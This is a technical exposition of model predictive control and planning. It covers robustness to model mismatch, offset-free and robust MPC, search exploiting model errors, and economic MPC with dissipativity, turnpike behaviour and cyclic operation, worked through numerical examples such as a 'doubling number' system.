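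Search alone did badly on the humanoid. With 2,000 samples per decision, a horizon of 30 steps and a perfect model, the planners scored at most 13 for walking forward, while a well-trained policy scored about 480. The planners sampled actions around zero, and few such samples keep a humanoid upright. When they instead drew candidates from a policy trained on successful movements, the best score rose to 187 with the perfect model and 338 with a learned one. That policy scored 277 without planning, so most of the improvement came from the policy, and adding planning with the perfect model lowered the score.

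Byravan and colleagues then trained a policy and a model from scratch. A planner chose about half of the actions during training, and the policy learned from the results. On the target-pose task, the planner improved the behaviour, but when they removed it, the policy was only about as good as one trained without a planner. They suspect that the planner's actions differed too much from the policy's own for the learning algorithm to make good use of them.

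Adding *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, solved this. The policy could then reportedly replace the planner without loss of performance. The planner used 250 samples and looked ten steps ahead, so matching it is easier than matching an exact optimizer.

### Chess without search

Chess programs have traditionally searched through possible moves and replies. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues built one that plays at grandmaster level without this search. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024) describes it as a trained position evaluator with 270 million parameters. The network had learned enough about good play that the program didn't need to search ahead.

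The same year, Gundawar and colleagues showed that adding lookahead still helps a strong player. Their program tries each legal move, uses one chess engine to predict the reply, and uses another to evaluate the resulting position. It beat the evaluating engine whether that engine was weak or strong, by a wide margin at short time limits and a smaller one at long limits. Most of the engines they describe already search, so the results are only indirect evidence about a network that doesn't. However, Gundawar and colleagues consider Ruoss and colleagues' network well suited to evaluating the positions. The program needs one prediction and one evaluation for every legal move, although a computer can run these in parallel.

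The doubling number, without limits on its input, shows why a little search helps an imperfect evaluation. The exact value function is 4.236x². A controller that looks one step ahead using 3x² as the terminal cost, which is 29% too low, has a total cost only 2.3% above the optimum. With 4x², which is 5.6% too low, the excess is 0.05%. Reducing the evaluation error by a factor of five therefore reduces the excess cost by a factor of about fifty. Gundawar and colleagues relate this effect to Newton's method, whose errors also shrink faster and faster near the solution. The effect depends on a reasonable starting point, which here means a stored value above x².

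### What a stored policy can't take in

An online optimizer can use a new goal, limit or model as soon as someone enters it, while a stored policy contains answers only to the problem its designer solved.

The table can handle some changes if the designer plans for them. Bemporad shows that it can include targets, measured disturbances and the values of the limits as extra variables alongside the state. For example, the doubling number can be made to settle at a target r between −1 and 1 by changing the stage cost to (x − r)² + u². The middle formula then becomes −1.5x + 0.5r, still cut off at −1 and 1. One table works for every target in that range, while the original table would always bring x back to zero.

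A limit that wasn't planned for requires a new table. Suppose the engineer later requires that no predicted state exceed 0.3. At x = 0.64 the old table gives −0.96, which takes x to 0.32 and exceeds the limit. An optimizer with the new limit applies −0.98, which takes x to 0.3. The correct table has a new region between 0.6 and 0.65, with the formula 0.3 − 2x, and above 0.65 no plan is allowed. Cutting off the old formula at −1 and 1 would not produce these changes.

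A change in the model can be worse. If x begins to triple at each step without control, x still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step under the old formula. An optimizer with the corrected model would apply −2.54x when x is near zero, which more than halves x at every step.

| | Search at every step | Stored table | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Model, cost and solver | Often grows exponentially with the number of limits | The designer's choice, with larger networks usually more accurate |
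| Computing time per step | Longest, and may miss the deadline | Very short for small systems | Short and fixed |
| Match to the optimizer | Exact if the solver finishes | Exact | Approximate |
| New target | Immediate | Immediate if the target is a variable in the table | Possible if training covered it |
| New kind of limit, or new model | Change the problem and solve it | Recompute the table | Generate new examples and retrain |

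Search has the advantage in the last two rows only if it can find good plans for the new problem. Byravan and colleagues found that starting with a model learned on an earlier task gave little improvement, even when the new task was the same as the earlier one. They had expected the model to help with new tasks, because a robot's body moves by the same physics whatever its goal. They think the planner, which could use only a small number of samples, was held back by the lack of a good policy to suggest actions. Reusing a policy from an earlier task didn't solve the problem either. Robots that started with a policy trained to walk forward learned the target poses more slowly and ended up worse at the task, because the policy kept suggesting the narrow range of movements used in walking.

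## How far does feedback make up for a wrong model?

Suppose the doubling number really grows by a factor of 2.2 at each step, while the controller's model still uses 2. The best policy for that model is u = −1.618x. From x = 1, the full plan is to apply −1.618, −0.618, −0.236, −0.090 and so on, which would bring x close to zero within a few steps if the model were right. The table shows what happens to the real x if the controller carries out this plan in open loop, and if it measures x and plans again at every step:

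| Step | Predicted x | Real x, open loop | Real x, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.60 | 0.11 |

The first step is the same in both runs because there is no error to measure yet. With feedback, the controller then finds x at 0.58 instead of 0.38 and applies −0.94 rather than the old plan's −0.62. Its total cost is 5.47, about 9% more than the 5.04 for a controller with the correct model.

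If the true growth factor is g, the policy multiplies x by g − 1.618 at every step. So x converges to zero for any g between 0.618 and 2.618, even though the controller never estimates g.

The open-loop column also shows how often the controller has to measure. If it applies two planned inputs before each new measurement, x shrinks to 0.66 of its value every two steps. If it applies three, x grows by a factor of 1.22 every three steps, so the system is unstable.

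### Errors that feedback leaves behind

Now suppose the growth factor is 2, as in the model, but something adds 0.1 to x at every step. The policy no longer brings x to zero. At x = 0 it applies no input, so the push moves x away again, and x settles where the correction and the push balance:

x = 0.382x + 0.1, so x = 0.162

A wrong growth factor can also leave a lasting error if the setpoint isn't zero. According to the model, holding x at 1 takes an input of −1, so the controller applies −1 − 1.618(x − 1). With a true factor of 2.2, holding x at 1 takes an input of −1.2, so x settles at 1.48 instead. The same mistake left no lasting error at a setpoint of zero because the prediction error is 0.2x, which is zero when x is zero.

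*Offset-free MPC* removes such errors by estimating the disturbance. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, divide it into three parts:

1. An estimator compares the measurements with the model's predictions and attributes the difference to a disturbance.
2. A target selector finds the state and input that would hold the setpoint if the disturbance continued.
3. A regulator, which is an ordinary MPC controller, steers the system toward that state and input.

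With the push, x first moves from 0 to 0.1. The estimator computes a disturbance of 0.1, the target selector changes the resting input from 0 to −0.1, and x falls to 0.038, then 0.015, and continues toward zero.

The estimated disturbance need not be the real cause. In the example with a setpoint of 1, the estimator can't represent a wrong growth factor, so its estimate is a push of 0.2. Near the setpoint the two have the same effect, and x settles at exactly 1. But the error disappears only if the disturbance stops changing. If the push increases by 0.01 at every step, the estimate is always one step old, which leaves an error of 0.016.

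Engineers have used offset-free MPC for over twenty years, but its theory assumed that the controlled system was stable and proved only that it would then reach its setpoint. Kuntz and Rawlings present the first general proof that offset-free MPC is stable for nonlinear systems. The proof requires quadratic costs, smooth equations for the plant and the model, a reliable estimator, and a sufficiently small mismatch between plant and model.

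### Robustness that comes with the design

An ordinary MPC controller, designed as if its model were exact, often tolerates some error. Engineers call this *inherent robustness*. Rawlings (2025) derives it in the lecture *Nonlinear model predictive control* from the standard stability proof, in which the cost of the best plan falls at every step by at least the stage cost. A small disturbance can raise the cost of the shifted plan only a little. Far from the goal, the fall is larger than this rise, so the state moves closer. Near the goal, the two can balance, and the state ends up in a region around the goal whose size depends on the disturbance. For the doubling number with a constant push, the edge of this region is at 1.618 times the push.

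The argument covers only small disturbances. Rawlings observes that every control system fails under a large enough one, and gives the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example.

Under some kinds of mismatch, the state still converges to the goal. *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) proves this for smooth systems with quadratic costs, if the goal remains a resting point of the real system and the mismatch is small enough. The growth factor of 2.2 with a setpoint of zero meets these conditions, but the constant push doesn't.

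The paper illustrates the result with a storage tank or a vehicle on a track, modelled as x' = x + u, where the real input is 1 + θ times as strong as the model assumes. The controller has a horizon of 2 and applies −0.6x near the target. From any start within 3 of the target, x converges for every θ between −1 and 7/3, so the real input can have anywhere from almost none to about 3.3 times the strength the model assumes. When θ is below −1, the input pushes in the wrong direction and x grows without limit. When θ is above 7/3, the controller overshoots so far that x never settles.

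The tank tolerates model error because it doesn't move by itself, so even a weak push toward the target helps. The policy −1.618x brings the doubling number to zero only if the real input is between 0.62 and 1.85 times as strong as the model assumes.

Kuntz and Rawlings also simulated swinging a pendulum from hanging to upright. Their model left out air resistance, approximated the motion in steps of 0.1 seconds, and set the motor's strength to 5. The controller still worked with moderate air resistance. As they raised the motor's true strength to 14, the pendulum swung more and more before it settled. When they made the motor too weak to overcome gravity, the pendulum no longer reached upright.

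Smoothness matters even when the model has the right resting point. In another of their examples, the next state is the square root of the magnitude of x + (1 + θ)u, with the sign kept. According to the model, an input of −x takes the state to zero in one step. If the real input is 1% too strong, a hundredth of x remains, and the square root of such a small number is much larger. A state of 0.0001 becomes 0.001 in magnitude, then 0.003, and eventually alternates between about 0.01 and −0.01. The controller is robust, since a small mismatch leaves a small error, but the state never settles at zero.

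Proofs of this kind seldom give engineers a usable number for how much mismatch is safe. Earlier bounds became weaker as the horizon grew and failed for an infinite one. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds that hold for every horizon, using the fact that a stable system shrinks old errors while new ones accumulate. The model must be exact at the target, and elsewhere its error may grow in proportion to the state and input. But for the doubling number with an infinite horizon, the paper's formulas guarantee stability only if the growth factor is off by less than a millionth, whereas the true limit is 0.618.

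### Controllers with no robustness at all

Some MPC controllers that are stable with an exact model fail under any disturbance, however small. Teel's *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* describes systems in which tiny disturbances keep the state a fixed distance from the target forever. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) traces such failures to limits on the state, or to terminal constraints combined with a short horizon.

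A system with two state variables, a and b, and an input u between 0 and 1 shows how the second kind can arise:

a' = (1 − u)a

b' = u√(a² + b²)

An input of 0 sets b to zero and leaves a unchanged. An input of 1 sets a to zero but sets b to the state's previous distance from zero. The stage cost is a² + b² + u², and every plan must reach zero in two steps.

From a = 0 and b = 1, the best plan applies 0 and reaches the target immediately, at a cost of 1. If a is 0.001 instead, the controller has to apply 1 first to bring a to 0, which leaves b at about 1, and then apply 0. This plan costs about 3, and it works if there is no disturbance. But if a disturbance adds 0.001, or even a billionth, to a at every step, the controller finds a above 0 each time and applies 1 again. It never gets to apply 0, and b never falls below 1.

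This happens because the optimal cost jumps from 1 to 3 as soon as a leaves zero. Each input should reduce that cost from 3 to 1, but each tiny push raises it back to 3. A horizon of 3 solves the problem here because it lets the controller remove b first, at a cost of about 2. The same pushes then leave the state within 0.003 of the target.

This danger doesn't extend to the linear controllers common in refineries. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) gives examples with nonlinear models. According to *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016), the 2004 paper also shows that MPC is robust when the model and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic.

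A continuous optimal cost is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study a system in which one input adds u to the first state variable and u³ to the second. When the horizon is 3 and plans must end at zero, the optimal cost jumps along a curve that runs up to the target. The controller is still robust because a single move takes the state away from the curve and the jumps shrink to zero near the target.

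### Planning for disturbances in advance

*Robust MPC* includes the disturbance in the planning problem. The designer sets a bound on the disturbance, for example that it never pushes x by more than 0.1 in either direction, and the controller must keep the system within all its limits for every disturbance within that bound.

*Tube MPC* plans with the undisturbed model and adds a fixed rule that pulls the real state back toward the plan. For the doubling number, with inputs between −1 and 1, let z be the planned state and v the planned input. The controller applies

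u = v − 1.618(x − z)

At every step, the gap between x and z shrinks to 38% of its size and then a new push changes it by at most 0.1, so it never exceeds 0.162. The real state stays inside a tube of that radius around the plan. The correction can use up to 0.262 of the available input, which leaves 0.738 for the plan. Likewise, if x must stay below 0.8, the plan must stay below 0.638.

In return, the designer gets a guarantee that x obeys its limits under every allowed push and ends within 0.162 of zero. The search takes about as long as in ordinary MPC, because the designer computes the tube beforehand. The disadvantage is that plans must be cautious, to leave room for the corrections. If the push could reach 0.4, the correction might need an input of 1.05, more than the whole range, and the solver would have no allowed plan. A stronger correction, −2(x − z), would still work because it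 needs at most 0.8. *Robustness and Robust Design of MPC for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* warns that tightening the limits to cover every disturbance can make plans very conservative or leave none.

*Min-max MPC* minimizes the worst-case cost. It can't do this well with a fixed sequence of inputs, because the doubling number could then be as far as 0.1 from the plan after one step, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 1.5 after four. The controller has to plan a different input for each disturbance it might observe. Even if each disturbance can only be −0.1 or 0.1, a twenty-step plan has about a million branches. This method achieves the lowest worst-case cost that any policy can guarantee over the horizon and is less cautious than a tube with a badly chosen correction, but the search is far slower.

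Both guarantees hold only within the designer's bound. A growth factor of 2.2 amounts to a push of 0.2x, so a bound of 0.1 covers it only while x is between −0.5 and 0.5. McAllister and Rawlings (2021) point out that the possible disturbances are hard to describe accurately and that solving the planning problem takes a lot of computation. They think feedback alone often provides enough robustness in industry. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) proposes combining MPC with *funnel control*, a feedback rule that needs no detailed model and reacts more strongly as the error approaches a set boundary.

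### How search selects the model's mistakes

The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose predicted cost is low only because the model is wrong.

Suppose the model is exactly right about most plans, whose costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan in a thousand exploits a flaw in the model, which predicts a cost of 2 when the real cost is 50. The planner draws plans at random and picks the best:

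| Plans compared | Chance of finding a flawed plan | Average predicted cost | Average real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.8 | 34.1 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 2.0 | 50.0 |

Up to a point, searching more finds better plans. Beyond it, the predictions keep improving while the real results become much worse.

Planning again doesn't necessarily help, because a new measurement can correct the state without correcting the model. Suppose a robot's map shows a door where there is only a painting of one. The robot drives up to it, measures its own position correctly, and searches again with the same map, so the best plan it finds still goes through the door.

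In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues addressed this problem in robots that learn their own models, with a method called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). They trained several neural networks on different resamplings of the same data, so that they would tend to agree where data was plentiful and disagree where it was scarce. The planner ran each candidate sequence through the networks many times and used the cross-entropy method to find a sequence with a low average cost. If only one of five networks had the flaw in the table, a flawed plan would have an average predicted cost of 40.4 instead of 2, and the planner would reject it.

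If all five networks had the flaw, the average would still be 2. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. More data makes the networks agree on the best model they can represent, but that model may still be wrong if it is too simple for the world. They cite work from 2020 in which an ensemble agreed on an inaccurate model.

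Their own experiments concern agents that use a model to train a policy, not to choose each action. An agent walks along a corridor to a prize, which it wins only if it arrives as a light reaches full brightness. The light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting it requires remembering an earlier step, and the model has no memory. In one version, the model assigns each of two prize lamps a one-in-three chance of coming on, which gives the agent a one-in-nine chance of the prize. Agents that relied on the model didn't learn a good policy, even when they simulated only one step ahead, while an agent with no model did. The model understated the value of a good plan, so the agents that searched with it overlooked that plan.

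Talvitie and colleagues then had agents rely less on the model when its simulated outcomes varied. This worked with two lamps. With ten, the chance of a prize under the model fell to one in 59,049, so nearly every simulation ended without one. Because the outcomes varied so little, the agents relied on the model and did worse than the agent that had no model. The method that worked reliably was to calculate the best and worst outcomes possible under the model, regardless of their probability, and use the model only where this range was narrow.

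### What feedback needs

Feedback can correct an error only if a measurement reveals it, early enough, while the controller is still able to reverse it.

Some errors never show up in the measurements. If a sensor reads 0.1 too high, the doubling number x settles at −0.262. Offset-free MPC brings the reading to zero, but the true x settles at −0.1, because a faulty sensor and a push can't be told apart from the data.

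The planner's own actions can also make errors harder to detect. In a simulated task from Kayalıbay's *Control with Spatial World Models* (2024), an agent has to reach another room through one of two corridors. One corridor corrupts its camera images, but ordinary MPC chooses it because the model covers only the movement and the cost of the route. In another task, the agent looks straight at a reflective surface and loses track of its position. Kayalıbay's *filter-aware MPC* learns to predict where the estimator will lose track of the state, and plans around those places. It avoids the failures in these tasks, though it does not act in order to gain information.

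A late measurement also makes the controller less tolerant of a wrong model. Suppose each reading of the doubling number arrives one step late, and the controller uses its model to predict the present state. The prediction is exact if the model is correct. But the range of true growth factors for which x converges shrinks from 0.618–2.618 to 1.382–2.236. At a growth factor of 2.2, x eventually falls by only 7% per step, compared with 42% when the readings are on time.

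Limits on the input can make an error impossible to reverse. With inputs between −1 and 1, the controller can recover from any x below 1 according to the model. If the real growth factor is 2.2, it can recover only from x below 0.833. If x starts at 0.9, it grows to 0.98, 1.16 and 1.54, even though the controller measures it exactly and applies its full force of −1 at every step. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (2022) notes that the usual guarantees hold only for a limited set of starting states and for small disturbances, so a controller can run out of allowed plans during operation. A designer who suspects that the real growth factor could be 10% higher than the model's would have to keep x below 0.833 from the start.

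## What changes when there is no setpoint, only a quantity to maximise?

Every controller so far has had a target chosen in advance, such as x = 0 or a room temperature. But companies run plants to make money, and setpoints are only a means to that end. *Economic MPC* drops the setpoint and defines the stage cost by profit, output or energy consumption. The controller then has to work out where the system should operate, and sometimes the best operation never settles to a steady state.

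### Two layers or one

Industry usually splits economic optimisation and control between two layers. Rawlings (2022), in *Economic Model Predictive Control*, describes an upper layer that uses a steady-state model of the plant to find the most profitable steady state. It sends this state as a setpoint to an ordinary MPC controller, usually with a linear model, whose objective function contains no prices.

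Rawlings lists several drawbacks. The models in the two layers may disagree, and engineers have to refit the linear one when the setpoint changes. The arrangement also assumes that the plant settles much faster than economic conditions change, which may be false. The lower layer can't account for the cost of reaching the setpoint.

An economic growth model from Grüne and Stieler (2014), in *Asymptotic stability and transient optimality of economic MPC without terminal conditions*, shows how much the last drawback can matter. An economy with capital k produces 5k^0.34 in each period. It consumes an amount c, and the rest becomes the next period's capital:

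k' = 5k^0.34 − c

The reward is ln c, the natural logarithm of consumption, so each extra unit of consumption adds less reward than the one before. The stage cost is −ln c. The best level of capital the economy could hold forever is 2.234, which gives an output of 6.572 and consumption of 4.337.

Suppose capital starts at 0.5, which gives an output of 3.95. A tracking controller that reaches the setpoint as fast as possible invests 2.234 immediately and leaves 1.72 for consumption. The reward-maximising policy invests 34% of output in every period, so consumption is 2.61, 3.65 and 4.09 in the first three periods and capital approaches 2.234 gradually. Compared with consuming 4.337 from the start, the tracking controller loses 0.93 units of reward on the way to the setpoint, while the reward-maximising policy loses 0.77.

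Rawlings points out that the profitable behaviour may be to approach a setpoint quickly from one side and slowly from the other. A standard tracking cost doesn't express this, even if an engineer tunes the controller to move more slowly.

### Short horizons in the growth model

Now let an economic MPC controller manage the economy, with no setpoint and no terminal cost. With a horizon of 1, it consumes everything, because its plan gives no value to capital left at the end. The next period has no capital and no output. (Grüne and Stieler prevent this by requiring an investment of at least 0.1, in which case consumption settles at 2.19.)

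With a horizon of 2, the controller plans to consume everything in the second period. If y is the present output, it therefore chooses k' to maximise

ln(y − k') + 0.34 ln k'

plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives k' = 0.34y/1.34, so the controller invests 25.4% of output. The same method gives the share for longer horizons:

| Horizon | Share of output invested | Capital settles at | Consumption settles at |
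|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25.4% | 1.434 | 4.218 |
| 3 | 31.3% | 1.971 | 4.326 |
| 4 | 33.1% | 2.146 | 4.336 |
| No end | 34% | 2.234 | 4.337 |

Each of these controllers settles at a level of capital that follows from the reward, the model and the horizon, although none was given a level to aim for. From a horizon of 2 onwards, each extra step cuts the shortfall in consumption by a factor of about ten.

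### Why the standard stability proof breaks

The standard stability proof relies on a stage cost that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Write x_s and u_s for the best resting state and the input that holds it, and suppose that every plan must end at x_s. For V_N, the cost of the best plan, the proof's shifting argument then gives

V_N(x(1)) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + ℓ(x_s, u_s)

In a tracking problem, the last term is zero, so V_N falls until the system reaches the goal. An economic cost can fall below its value at the best resting state. In the growth model, consuming the whole output at a capital of 2.234 gives a reward of 1.88 for that period, while staying at that capital gives 1.47. When the reward exceeds the resting reward, the inequality allows V_N to rise, so we can no longer use V_N to prove stability.

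The inequality still gives a bound on the average cost. Adding it up over T steps and dividing by T gives

average cost ≤ ℓ(x_s, u_s) + [V_N(x(0)) − V_N(x(T))] / T

If the stage cost has a lower bound, so does V_N. The bracket therefore can't grow without limit, and the last term vanishes as T increases. So in the long run, the controller does at least as well on average as the best resting state. This is the average-performance theorem of Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012), in *On Average Performance and Stability of Economic Model Predictive Control*.

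The theorem holds even if the system never settles, but it requires an exact model and a designer who has already calculated the best resting state for the terminal constraint. It bounds only the long-run average, which guarantees little about any particular month. Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, point out that the cost over a finite time could be arbitrarily large without violating the bound.

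### When resting is best

To prove that the system settles, the theory needs a condition that makes resting the best long-run behaviour. The condition is *strict dissipativity*. It holds if there is a *storage function* λ, which assigns a number to every state and has a lower limit, such that for every allowed state and input

λ(f(x, u)) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(x_s, u_s) − α(d)

Here d is the distance of the state and input from x_s and u_s, and α is a function that is zero at d = 0 and increases with d. The left side is the change in storage. If a step costs less than resting, the right side is negative, so storage must fall by at least the cost saved. Storage can't fall forever, so no behaviour can cost less than resting in the long run.

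In the growth model, Grüne and Stieler use λ = 0.2306k, which values each unit of capital at 0.2306 units of reward. This slope equals 1/4.337, the extra reward from consuming one more unit when consumption is 4.337. Consuming the whole output at the best resting state gains 0.42 units of reward in that period but uses up capital worth 0.2306 × 2.234 = 0.52, a net loss of 0.10. With capital valued this way, every other departure from the best resting state also gives a net loss.

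The storage function also repairs the stability proof. Define a new stage cost, called the *rotated* cost:

L(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(x_s, u_s) + λ(x) − λ(f(x, u))

By strict dissipativity, L is zero at the best resting state x_s and positive everywhere else, as the standard proof requires. Summing L along a plan cancels every storage term except the first and last, which are fixed because the plan starts at the measured state and must end at x_s. Replacing ℓ with L therefore changes every plan's total by the same amount, so the controller that maximises profit makes the same choices as one that minimises L. By the standard proof, those choices bring the system to x_s.

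The storage function has to exist, but the designer doesn't have to know it. Computing it can be hard for a nonlinear system. Faulwasser and colleagues report that the condition is also nearly necessary, because a storage function exists if resting is the best long-run behaviour and the system is sufficiently controllable.

### The turnpike

Without a terminal constraint, the last storage term depends on where the plan ends, so the plan that minimises the rotated cost may not minimise the original cost. The theory then relies on the *turnpike property*, which *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) describes as the tendency of long optimal plans to spend most of their time near a steady state or some more general set. Similarly, a driver on a long trip joins the motorway, or turnpike, stays on it for most of the way, and leaves it near the destination. According to Faulwasser and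 colleagues, John von Neumann observed such behaviour in 1945, and Robert Dorfman and his co-authors coined the term in 1958.

A ten-period plan for the growth model, starting with a capital of 0.5, has this shape:

0.50, 1.34, 1.88, 2.11, 2.19, 2.21, 2.21, 2.17, 2.04, 1.62, 0

Only four of the ten periods begin with capital more than 10% away from 2.234. In a plan of a hundred periods, the number is still four.

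Strict dissipativity explains why the number of steps away from the best resting state stays the same as the plan gets longer. A plan that goes directly to that state and stays there has a bounded rotated cost, however long it is. This puts a limit, C, on the rotated cost of the best plan. Each step further than ε from the resting state and its input adds at least α(ε) to that cost, so the best plan can contain at most C/α(ε) such steps.

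Faulwasser and colleagues illustrate the property with the doubling number, x' = 2x + u. The stage cost is only u², x must stay between −2 and 2, and it starts at 2. The best ten-step plan takes x through

2, 1.00, 0.51, 0.27, 0.16, 0.12, 0.16, 0.27, 0.51, 1.00, 2

The plan brings x close to zero, where holding it takes little effort, and then saves effort by letting it grow back to the limit. An MPC controller replans before it reaches this last part, and holds x at 0.006 with a horizon of 10 and at 0.19 with a horizon of 5.

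For economic MPC without terminal conditions, Grüne and Stieler prove that the state approaches a neighbourhood of the best resting state if the problem is strictly dissipative and the system is sufficiently controllable. As the horizon increases, this neighbourhood shrinks, and the amount by which the average cost exceeds the best resting cost falls to zero. They also prove that, over a finite stretch, the controller's route has nearly the lowest cost among all routes that end at least as close to the best resting state.

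With random disturbances, the system can't settle at a single state. *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (2025) replaces the steady state with a random process whose statistics don't change over time. It proves that, as the horizon increases, the controller's average cost can come arbitrarily close to the cost of the best such process.

### When the best behaviour is a cycle

Suppose a machine earns 1 for each step it stays in state A. Moving from A to B earns 4, but the machine must then return to A, which earns 0. Alternating between A and B earns an average of 2 per step, which is better than staying at A.

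No storage function can exist here. The inequality would require storage to fall by at least 3 on the way to B and rise by at most 1 on the way back. Storage would then be lower after every round trip, although the machine has returned to the same state.

Economic MPC doesn't always find the cycle. With a horizon of 2 and no terminal condition, the best plan from A is to stay and then move, which earns 5, while moving and returning earns only 4. The controller therefore stays, finds the same plan at the next step, and stays again, earning an average of 1 forever. A horizon of 3 solves the problem, because moving, returning and moving again earns 8. But with a horizon of 4 or any longer even number, a plan that starts by staying ties for the best, so whether the machine ever leaves A depends on how the solver breaks ties.

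The classical scheme can fail on systems that are best operated in a cycle. Müller and Grüne (2016) give a counterexample in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints for optimal periodic behavior*. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022) state in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* that the scheme can be far from optimal on such systems even with arbitrarily long horizons.

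Several changes help, and each of them makes the horizon-2 controller cycle:

- Require every plan to end at A. The controller can no longer plan to finish with the profitable move, so it compares 4 for a round trip with 2 for staying.
- Apply both planned inputs before planning again. The machine stays at A once and then alternates. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) describes this remedy, which requires the designer to know the length of the cycle.
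- Give later rewards less weight, in a straight line. With weights of 1 and ½, moving first scores 4 and staying first scores 3. This is the method of Schwenkel and colleagues, who prove that it approaches the best average as the horizon increases, without knowing the cycle in advance.

The theory for cycles is still developing. *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (2026) extends strict dissipativity to cycles, including those that pass through the same state more than once.

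A chemical reactor can also produce more by cycling than by staying at rest. Faulwasser and colleagues describe one that turns a raw material into a desired product and a waste product. Its controller adjusts the heating to make as much of the desired product as possible. At the best resting state, the concentration of the desired product is 0.0846. A cycle that lasts 11.4 units of time raises the average to 0.0954, which is 13% higher. They required every plan to end at the best resting state, but the reactor still didn't settle there.

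Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings, in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, consider unsteady operation acceptable in some chemical reactors but undesirable in other applications. Rawlings notes that much equipment isn't designed for strongly unsteady operation and that operators may not accept it.

A designer who wants steady operation can add a penalty on the input's deviation from its resting value. In the reactor example, adding half the square of this deviation to the stage cost made the system settle, but lost the gain from cycling. *Economic model predictive control* (Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, 2017) describes another method, in which the controller maximises profit but must also reduce a separate tracking cost at every step. One parameter sets how fast the system must settle, so the designer can choose how much profit to seek while it settles.

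### Results from buildings

The best-documented large installation in Rawlings's account has heated and cooled 155 buildings at Stanford University since December 2015. Every 15 minutes, the software optimises a ten-day forecast based on weather, electricity prices, demand and the available equipment. The plant ran autonomously about 90% of the time, and its operating costs were 10% to 15% lower than under the best team of trained operators.

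This comparison shows that the whole system works well, but not how much of the saving comes from dropping the setpoint, because the system was compared with operators rather than with an MPC controller that tracks setpoints. The plant still uses setpoints, but they now follow from a forecast that includes prices and the plant's behaviour over time. An upper layer decides how much heating and cooling to produce and store, and lower layers turn this into temperature and equipment setpoints for simple feedback controllers.

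Rawlings also gives a more direct comparison, in a simulation of a building with two chillers, a storage tank and electricity prices that vary over the day. The best daily cycle cools the building before prices peak and costs 127.79. When the building started warm and the tank empty, a controller that tracked this cycle had a cost of 167.43. An economic controller whose plans only had to end on the cycle had a cost of 161.51, or 3.5% less. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from having a good cycle to aim for.

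Recent field results are harder to interpret. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a 30-day test in an occupied house in Lafayette, Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. The reported energy saving of 20.9% is for a reinforcement-learning controller that first learned from historical data, not for MPC. That controller's objective combined total and peak energy use with a penalty for temperature deviations, so it still had a target for comfort. The controller also took a third less effort to deploy than MPC, which suggests that for homes, the work of building a model may matter as much as the quality of the search.

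For some equipment there is hardly any field evidence. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (2025), itself a field study, found only three earlier experimental studies of controllers for these heaters, one in a laboratory and two in the field.

### What an open-ended objective leaves to the designer

Without a setpoint, the designer doesn't have to know the best state in advance. In *NMPC without terminal constraints*, Grüne simulates 64 agents that should all gather at one point but must stay at least 0.1 apart, so they can't all reach it. Calculating their best arrangement beforehand would be a separate problem. A controller with a horizon of 6 and no terminal conditions moved them as close to the point as possible, finding the arrangement as part of its ordinary search.

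The limits matter more, however. In the doubling example with stage cost u², only the limit on x makes the controller act. Without that limit, the best plan at every horizon is to apply no input, and x doubles forever with zero stage cost. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies stage costs of this kind, which don't depend on the state. It proves that a controller with state limits and a terminal constraint makes the state converge to the set of best resting states.

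An economic controller may also stay at a limit indefinitely. Faulwasser and colleagues simulate another reactor in which the controller maximises the rate of production, and the flow into the reactor stays at its upper limit throughout the run. If someone has set that limit a little too high, the controller will keep the flow too high all the time.

Without a setpoint, the controller needs a new way to enforce limits on averages. With a setpoint, the plant's long-run average use of raw material is its use at the setpoint, so engineers can check it once, when they choose the setpoint. An economic controller may never settle, so it has to track use while it runs. Müller, Angeli and colleagues show in *Convergence in economic model predictive control with average constraints* that this requires an extra constraint that changes over time. Roughly, the controller adds what the plant has already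 used to what it would use under the current plan, and keeps the total within the allowance for the whole period.

Suppose each move from A to B uses one unit of raw material, and the average must not exceed a quarter of a unit per step. The machine can then make one round trip every four steps and stay at A for the other two. Its average reward falls from 2 to 1.5.

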